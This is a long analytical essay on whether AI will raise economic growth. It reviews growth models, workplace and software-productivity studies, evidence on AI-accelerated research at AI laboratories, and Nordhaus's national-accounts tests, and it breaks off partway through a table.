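They stress that their baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual growth is enormously uncertain, and they do not call it a forecast. They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Their baseline would make people about twice as rich by then, while making them ten times as rich would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. This is a good check on careless predictions, but it cannot show what AI will do, since a tenfold increase is hard to imagine whether or not it is possible. RAND's calibrated model of 2025 to 2045 produced a result of similar size, in which embracing AI agents could raise economic growth by 3.8 percentage points.

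The second assumption is the weak-links argument applied to consumers. Suppose automated goods make up half of spending and their output grows by 20 percent a year, while the output of everything else, such as childcare and live music, grows by 1 percent. Total growth is 10.5 percent at first. But if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, people spend a shrinking share of their money on automated goods as these become cheaper. Growth falls to 3.9 percent after ten years and 1.6 percent after twenty, even though the output of automated goods still grows by 20 percent a year. To keep growth high, AI would have to keep spreading to the goods and services that take up most of people's spending.

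The third assumption raises a different problem with demand. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. For every $100 the economy would have produced without AI, it produces $132. Workers receive about $59 of this instead of $60, and owners of capital receive about $73 instead of $40. Workers as a group could not buy any of the extra output, so growth would depend on owners choosing to spend or invest it. Korinek and his co-authors acknowledge that their model cannot produce a slump in which job losses reduce spending, which leads to more job losses. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people always invest a fifth of output, so the problem cannot arise there either. A shortage of demand seems more likely to interrupt fast growth than to prevent it permanently, because governments can redistribute income and owners can invest.

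The fifth assumption is not strictly necessary. GATE produces growth above 20 percent without any growth in total factor productivity, and the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from research. Very fast automation is enough to produce double-digit growth for a few years, although automated research would make that growth easier to sustain. Moll and Imas have a stronger case with the first two assumptions, because every simulation of very fast growth requires them.

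### Whether AI could remove the weak links

Weak links slow growth only while people still do some essential tasks. Jones notes that earlier machines took over physical work and a few narrow kinds of mental work, which made human intelligence more valuable. A machine that could do everything a person can would leave no essential tasks for people. Past automation also needed a new invention for almost every task, such as the combine harvester for threshing. A sufficiently general AI could move from one task to the next without waiting for another invention.

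*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that the parameters in Jones and Tonetti's model, which are calibrated on the last 40 years or more, may not hold once AI arrives. It also objects that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so AI cannot speed up its own development in particular. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), also critical of the model, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than Jones does.

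The objection is a good reason not to treat 2.5 percent growth by 2075 as a forecast. The computer-industry simulation partly addresses it, because growth still takes decades to explode even though machines improve much faster in that simulation than they have in the economy as a whole. But the simulation starts at the computer industry's past pace, with machines taking over about 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year, and automation speeds up from there. If AI took over half of the remaining tasks in the next ten years, or nearly 7 percent a year, automation would start at a pace that the simulation reaches only after years of acceleration.

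### The parameters that decide the result

Three parameters account for most of the difference between the simulations: the share of tasks that machines can do, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the speed of automation. The table shows the highest output that the first two allow, as a multiple of today's, assuming machines can do unlimited amounts of their tasks, people move freely to the remaining tasks, and buildings and equipment keep pace.

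| Elasticity between tasks | Machines do 30% of tasks | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 0.6 (GATE) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 345 |

The elasticity matters little when machines do 30 percent of tasks but a great deal when they do 90 percent. Economists who agree about the effects of today's AI can therefore disagree completely about those of much more capable AI. Their estimates of the elasticity also come from data on machines that could do only some kinds of work.

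If automation can raise output only up to a ceiling, the growth rate depends on how quickly automation happens. A fourfold rise in output over 15 years means growth of 9.7 percent a year, which would be the largest technology boom in US history. Spread over 50 years, the same rise means growth of 2.8 percent a year, which would be hard to distinguish from business as usual.

Every number in the table is still a level effect. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do even 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do every task, growth rises without limit. Historical data cannot settle whether machines will ever do the last few tasks. It is easier to study how much AI saves on each task and how much work firms hand over to it, because firms already use it.

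## Workplace studies: from faster tasks to more output

Economists usually find that AI speeds up people's tasks much more than it increases their output. Writing code, for example, is only one step in producing software. Somebody still has to review the code, release the program and find users for it.

### Faster work on single tasks

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve and let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant. The assistant improved performance at every level of education and helped less educated people the most.

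Real jobs combine many tasks, and AI speeds up some more than others. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months in 2023 and 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31 percent reduction. But they spent as long in meetings as before and did not write significantly more documents.

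A worker can answer email differently without asking anyone, but changing how a team holds meetings requires the team to agree. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, so the trial could not test what happens when a whole firm reorganises around AI. The tools were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

### Doctors with more time but few extra patients

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. One scribe cut note-writing time by 9.5 percent compared with the control group, while the other had no statistically significant effect. Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits out of ten, so regular use might save more time.

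A larger study, which did not assign scribes at random, also measured how many patients doctors saw. Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, users spent 16 fewer minutes a day writing notes, a drop of 10 percent. Their total time in patient records fell by only 13 minutes, or 3 percent. Over a five-day week of seeing patients, that is about an hour, enough for two half-hour appointments, but users saw half an extra patient a week, which brought in $167 a month.

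Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, found no change in the number of visits or the length of appointments among 125 users. Doctors seem to have used most of the saved time for something else. They may have spent some of it resting, since physicians in the randomized trial reported less exhaustion, a benefit that output figures don't measure.

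### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

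The company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer's output had risen from 21 to 44 pull requests a month. Part of the rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods give gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, although these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

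The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44 percent in newer parts of the code. In parts from before 2022, the gain was 12 percent and not statistically significant.

Reviewers could not keep up because the company had three times as many pull requests but only one and a half times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. People also reviewed less thoroughly, commenting on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent.

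Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but the reversal rate would not reveal code that works now and becomes hard to maintain later. He and his colleagues also did not measure what the extra code achieved for customers. They regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending.

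That spending also matters for total factor productivity, because AI services count as an input. Spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. But $856 is small compared with an engineer's monthly salary, so the cost of AI would offset only a small part of a 46 percent gain.

### From written code to software that people use

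Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, track the gains into later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compare developers who adopted AI with similar developers who were equally active a year earlier.

The table shows how much each generation of tools raised output at each stage, about six months after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write code while the developer works with them, and background agents complete whole tasks alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a published version of the software.

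| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rises by 180 percent, but releases rise by only 30 percent. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because background agents add commits but cannot publish releases. Without those agents, commits still rise by about 140 percent. Lines of code are the least informative measure, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job.

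Developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps at the start of a busy period. To see how much the timing could matter, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI. Commits rose by 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, far less than the 109 percent for interactive agents.

The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps did not rise. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Either the additional apps are worse, or good ones have trouble getting noticed. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which might provide much of the benefit.

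### The verification tax

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects this kind of loss to keep AI's effect on productivity small. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Computers made calculation and access to information faster, and people could usually rely on the results. Even a spreadsheet with wrong inputs does the arithmetic correctly. AI writes text and code that can be wrong while looking right, so an expert has to check it. Frey calls the burden of checking a "verification tax".

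Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief, and AI can draft one in minutes. If checking the draft takes four hours, the lawyer can finish about two and a half times as many briefs in the same time. If checking takes twelve hours, it is faster to write the brief without AI. Since drafting already takes only minutes, speeding it up would save almost no time, and a better model helps only if its drafts need less checking.

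Frey cites a study in which AI raised customer support workers' productivity by 14 percent, because their work is standardised and easy to check. He contrasts it with a trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19 percent slower, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and reviewing. He also describes a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell with citations invented by AI, which the opposing lawyers noticed first.

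The trial with programmers is now weak support for Frey's argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran it in early 2025 and started a second one that August. METR (2026), published about ten weeks before Frey's article, estimates that in the second trial AI reduced the time tasks took by 18 percent for ten of the original developers and by 4 percent for 47 new ones. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, but both probably understate the time saved, because between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

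Evidence from the software company supports Frey's account of where the bottleneck arises. Once AI made code quick to write, reviewers ran short of time, and pull requests written by AI took about 20 percent longer to get from a first human review to approval. But the company then had AI do much of the checking too, and the number of reversed changes did not increase. If this continues to work, verification is a temporary obstacle in programming. It may last longer in law and medicine, where mistakes can take years to appear and a person has to take responsibility for the result.

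Verification also cannot explain all of the loss. Doctors with scribes had time left over after checking their notes, yet saw few additional patients, and new apps may lack users because people have limited attention. Another cause is that AI changes which tasks people choose. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in minutes, far faster than by hand, but the chart may be worth little if the researcher would never have built it without AI.

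Earlier digital tools also had bottlenecks. Computers needed little checking, but firms had to reorganise before they gained much from using them. Frey has identified an additional obstacle for AI, but this does not show that AI faces larger obstacles overall.

### A trial in which output rose more than tasks

Reorganisation can also make the gain in output larger than the gain on tasks. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received AI models and technical training during a ten-week programme (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). The treatment group also saw case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended general workshops on running a business.

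Startups in the treatment group found 44 percent more uses for AI than those in the control group and completed 12 percent more tasks. They were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment and no more workers than the control group did. Both groups had the same access to AI, so the difference came from knowing where to use it.

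The revenue figure is less impressive than it sounds. Startups often begin with almost no revenue, so doubling it may take only a few customers, and the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Some of the revenue may also have come from competitors, in which case total output rose by less. Still, the trial shows that firms with the same AI tools can get very different results, and that using AI in the wrong places is part of the reason faster tasks don't fully translate into more output.

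### Following the loss as models improve

Randomized trials can establish that AI caused a gain, but only for particular tools, jobs and periods. Longer studies can show how firms reorganize, but they give weaker evidence that AI caused any gain. Neither kind of study can detect a lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy.

Both views of AI predict large gains on individual tasks, so these gains can't show which view is right. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues) describes the results of field tests as encouraging, but electric motors also made individual tasks much faster without permanently raising growth. It is more informative to measure how much of the gain on tasks is lost before it reaches final output. Better AI will add less and less to final output if people remain a bottleneck at later stages, but output should keep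 rising with each generation of models if AI takes over those stages too.

Demirer and colleagues' model gives a way to test this. Using the results for autocomplete, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next, which makes the two strong complements. The gain then passes from stage to stage as follows:

output multiple at a stage = (0.75 × previous multiple^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

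The formula, applied once for each of the five later stages, reduces autocomplete's 228 percent gain in lines of code to a 9 percent gain in releases. An unlimited supply of code gives almost exactly the same result. If AI only wrote code, further improvements in its coding would therefore add almost nothing to releases.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, about twice that ceiling, so in this model they must also have helped at later stages. This is early evidence that the bottleneck is moving, even though releases rose by less than a fifth as much as commits with interactive agents, compared with more than a quarter as much with autocomplete. When stages are complements, a smaller share of a larger coding gain reaches releases, so a better test than this ratio is whether releases rise by more than faster coding alone could produce.

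Whether the gains continue also depends on what is causing them. Gains from experience should level off once people have learned to use the tools, but gains from better models could continue for as long as the models improve. He and colleagues find that developers' output rises as they gain experience with AI, but cannot separate this from the effect of better models, which arrived over the same months. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted the agent Claude Code soon after its release. These early adopters' output rose sharply when a much better model, Opus 4.5, came out. The output of people using autocomplete, whose underlying model had not changed, showed no later rise.

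These gains are becoming harder to track because fewer people are willing to work without AI. One developer in METR's second trial completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. These would make speed easier to measure, but they would not show how much of the work reaches customers.

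## Studies of AI in research

If AI is changing how growth is produced, the change should appear in research before it appears in output. Baily and colleagues judge that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and an invention in the method of invention, like the microscope. They look for evidence in how people use it.

### Adoption, patents and earnings calls

In the 2026 version of their study, Baily and colleagues report that survey estimates of how far AI has spread vary widely. The US Census Bureau found 17 percent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey, which mostly surveys large corporations, found 88 percent in November 2025. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. Inventions that build on AI include software that handles medical appointments and insurance claims. The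 core technology has also become much cheaper. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and the price per unit of computing on graphics chips fell almost 60-fold between 2007 and 2024.

The evidence for the comparison with the microscope is weaker. Generative AI can sharpen blurred telescope images, find patterns in huge collections of text, simulate a material before anyone makes it and draft grant applications. Baily and colleagues use three indicators to assess whether researchers benefit. US patents related to AI rose by about half after 2018 and have stayed at that level. Programmers account for a far larger share of the use of Anthropic's Claude than of the workforce, and scientists are overrepresented nearly as much. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research when talking to investors.

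None of these indicators measures the number of discoveries. The main rise in patents came before ChatGPT and reflects research on AI more than research done with AI. Heavy use of Claude shows that scientists find it convenient, and companies have reasons to mention AI to investors whether or not it works. The 2026 abstract therefore calls the evidence "suggestive".

Baily and colleagues also doubt whether generative AI will raise productivity growth above its recent trend. Scientists were already using older forms of machine learning to predict the properties of new alloys, which saved them physical experiments. Such gains are part of the existing trend and may be fading, so generative AI has to replace them before it can raise growth above that trend.

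### The pace of progress at Anthropic

AI companies use AI in research more heavily than almost anyone else, so they are a good place to look for its effects. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

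METR's main measure combines many tests of AI models into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4.

METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help, rather than 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. But it finds that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck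 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic supplied the data and had the right to redact anything that was not public. It removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR depends on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. METR therefore had no direct financial reason to exaggerate.

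Anthropic's own public estimate was lower. In an August report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

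Reasoning training, rather than AI agents, may explain the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. If AI agents had caused a new acceleration across the industry, progress in the best models should have sped up twice, but each company's progress sped up only once. Anthropic may have gained from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

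Another commentator, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits the scores well. There are too few models to tell which of these accounts is right. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by comparing seven kinds of trend, one of which treats reasoning models separately. The tests that models take are also becoming less useful as scores approach the maximum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds the same problem with publicly available models.

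Some estimates start from researchers' output instead of test scores. Anthropic reported that it was producing about eight times as much code as before. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that if coding used to take half of researchers' time, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is one, this would multiply total research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. One reader replied that easier coding lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often, in which case much of the extra code adds little.

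### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents finish work that researchers give them. In October 2026, agents completed without any help an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for running finished models.

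OpenAI held all the data and did the analysis itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, explains how the company measured success from January to July. An AI system judged the outcome of each task, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably favours tasks with clear answers. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

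By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, although they had more computing power too. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' work.

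The agents are also expensive. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher's use rose from more than $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. The October rate would come to $600,000 a year over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but a study that measures productivity as results per human researcher would still greatly exaggerate the gain.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), from the news site Decrypt. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.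 Google holds the data behind the index, so outsiders have to rely on its account here too.

The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if other sources of progress have weakened, because AI could then be responsible for a large part of each improvement while improvements arrive no faster than before. That would fit the business-as-usual view.

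### Pretraining loss

Most tests of AI become useless once models can answer nearly every question. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, therefore proposes measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of three means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures for the company's models so that AI developers could agree on shared safety limits.

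In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse the 13 models in this record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity was falling by 2 percent a year and is now falling by 14 percent. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead.

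METR could use only OpenAI's published figures. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so other researchers cannot repeat the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the sample is small and that, partway through the series, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

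gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a simple alternative explanation that does not involve AI doing research: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. The record shows little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. If gw is right, the decline in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki thinks the opposite is possible, with a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

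Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own curve in reply and points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

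The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's prediction loss showed a sharp break that broad measures of capability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing long answers, but presents this only as a hypothesis. A sevenfold acceleration in prediction therefore does not mean that AI progress, let alone research in general, has accelerated sevenfold.

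### Mathematics

Progress in AI measures research on only one technology. Results in mathematics are better evidence that AI can produce new knowledge, because people posed the problems long before AI worked on them and other people can check the answers.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the result with a version that a computer can check, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré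 conjecture, a central problem in topology, as GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows most clearly how research may be changing. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent running nonstop. No university could hire 10,000 mathematicians for four days. In this case, research effort depended on computing power rather than on the number of trained people, a condition growth models require for growth to accelerate.

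People may still have supplied an important idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of a stronger result, also with a lot of help from AI. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for choosing the approach, but not whether they could carry it out.

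AI has also extended older methods without replacing them. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes AI-assisted searches that raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The rank measures how many independent solutions the curve's equation has. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence of its average productivity, because companies announce the problems their models solve and rarely publish the failures. Mathematics also needs no experiments, whereas a chemist with a million promising molecules still has to test which ones work.

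### Experiments, medicine and engineering

Outside mathematics, there is plenty of evidence that scientists use AI but much less that it helps them discover more. OpenAI (2026) describes rapid growth in the number of researchers using its models to work on open problems, interpret data and plan experiments. Kevin Weil, who runs the company's science programme, suggests that science is starting to accelerate but calls it "still early". This is a company's account of its own product, and more use does not necessarily mean more discoveries.

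Counts of scientific papers show a large increase in output, which is not necessarily an increase in knowledge. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, compared researchers before and after they appeared to start writing with AI. Their output rose by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. But sophisticated writing, which used to be a sign of a better paper, became a sign of a worse one among papers written with AI. Reviewers now have more papers to read and can rely less on the quality of the writing to judge which ones deserve their time.

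*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and a wider range of AI methods. It analyses 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Some of this difference probably arises because productive scientists are more likely to adopt new tools. The range of topics scientists studied shrank by almost 5 percent as AI spread. AI works best where there is already a lot of data, so it may draw scientists from new questions to established ones.

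Physical experiments are harder to speed up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The result may not apply to experienced scientists using current models, but it does show that good written advice is not enough to make somebody good at laboratory work.

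AI can get around this bottleneck by reducing the number of experiments that scientists need. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 possible battery materials and can make and test 50 a year. Testing them all would take 20 years. If a model can reliably pick the most promising 50, the engineer can finish in one. But making a model that reliable often requires experiments that nobody has done. In medicine, a model of a disease cannot replace a trial until doctors know that it predicts what happens in patients.

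The gains should therefore be largest in software and mathematics, smaller in fields such as materials science, where simulation can replace some experiments, and smallest where researchers have to wait for cells, crops or patients. Even within programming, the gains are uneven in OpenAI's own figures.

### How AI could slow the growth of knowledge

Research assistance could also reduce future discoveries by changing how people learn. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model people who need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation to make good decisions. People who study a problem for themselves also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. Accurate advice from AI makes such study less worthwhile. In the model, if the advice is accurate enough, people learn so little for themselves that shared knowledge eventually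 collapses.

The model describes learning in society as a whole, but the same thing could happen in research. Young scientists become experts partly by doing the routine work that AI is now taking over. Suppose knowledge grows by 2 percent a year, and AI doubles each expert's productivity but reduces the number of people who become experts by 60 percent. Suppose also that careers last 30 years and that growth is proportional to the total work of all experts.

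| Years after researchers adopt AI | Experts compared with today | Growth of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 80% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 60% | 2.4% |
| 25 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 40% | 1.6% |

Growth doubles at first and stays above its old rate for 25 years, then falls below what it would have been without AI. The total stock of knowledge is still about 27 percent higher in year 30, so the damage would be easy to miss, and a study of the first ten years would find only benefits.

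This outcome depends on AI remaining a tool that needs experts to direct it. A shortage of human experts would matter much less if AI systems could choose good problems and judge the results themselves. The outcome also depends on how universities respond, since they could train students without AI, just as schools teach arithmetic to children who own calculators. There is no direct evidence yet that the supply of experts is falling for this reason.

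### What a lasting rise would look like

Research productivity is the growth in knowledge that a given research effort produces. Bloom and his co-authors found that it has halved every 13 years in the United States. If ideas keep getting harder to find at that pace, AI has to keep improving research just to prevent a decline. The table starts at 100 and assumes that pace continues.

| Year | No help from AI | AI doubles research efficiency once | AI doubles it every 13 years | AI doubles it every 6.5 years |
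|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 13 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 26 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 400 |

A single doubling would be a remarkable achievement, but it gains at most 13 years. Even if METR's estimate for Anthropic is exactly right and applies to every field, it measures one such doubling and does not show whether another will follow.

A lasting rise in research productivity would have to continue through several generations of AI and reach fields that depend on experiments. Bloom and his co-authors measured progress in chip density, crop yields and medical treatment, and these measures would be more informative now than counts of papers or lines of code. If AI were changing how knowledge grows, each dollar spent on research, including on computing, would buy steadily more progress in most of these fields.

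Research could also speed up without becoming more productive in this sense, if cheap AI agents raised total research effort fast enough. The sign of this would be that laboratories could double their computing power without hiring scientists and get close to twice as many useful results, as they would with agents but not with tools. OpenAI's agents may already have reached this point in parts of mathematics. In drug development, the first sign would be a rise in the share of AI-designed drugs that pass human trials, years before any effect on how many new treatments patients receive.

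## National accounts: signs that separate a boom from a new growth mode

Faster research changes the growth rate only if it raises output, so national accounts (the official statistics on a country's output, income and investment) should eventually show whether AI has started a new growth mode. But an ordinary technology boom would change many of the same statistics.

Nordhaus designed tests to tell a boom from a new growth mode. He simulated an economy in which machines easily replace workers, worked out how its statistics would change as growth accelerated, and looked for the same changes in US data. He calls the acceleration a singularity and dates it to when growth passes 20 percent a year.

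### Nordhaus's six tests

The table gives the results from Nordhaus's 2017 draft, which uses data up to about 2015.

| Test | Why it would signal acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Machines can keep replacing workers, so a shortage of workers does not hold back growth | Ambiguous |
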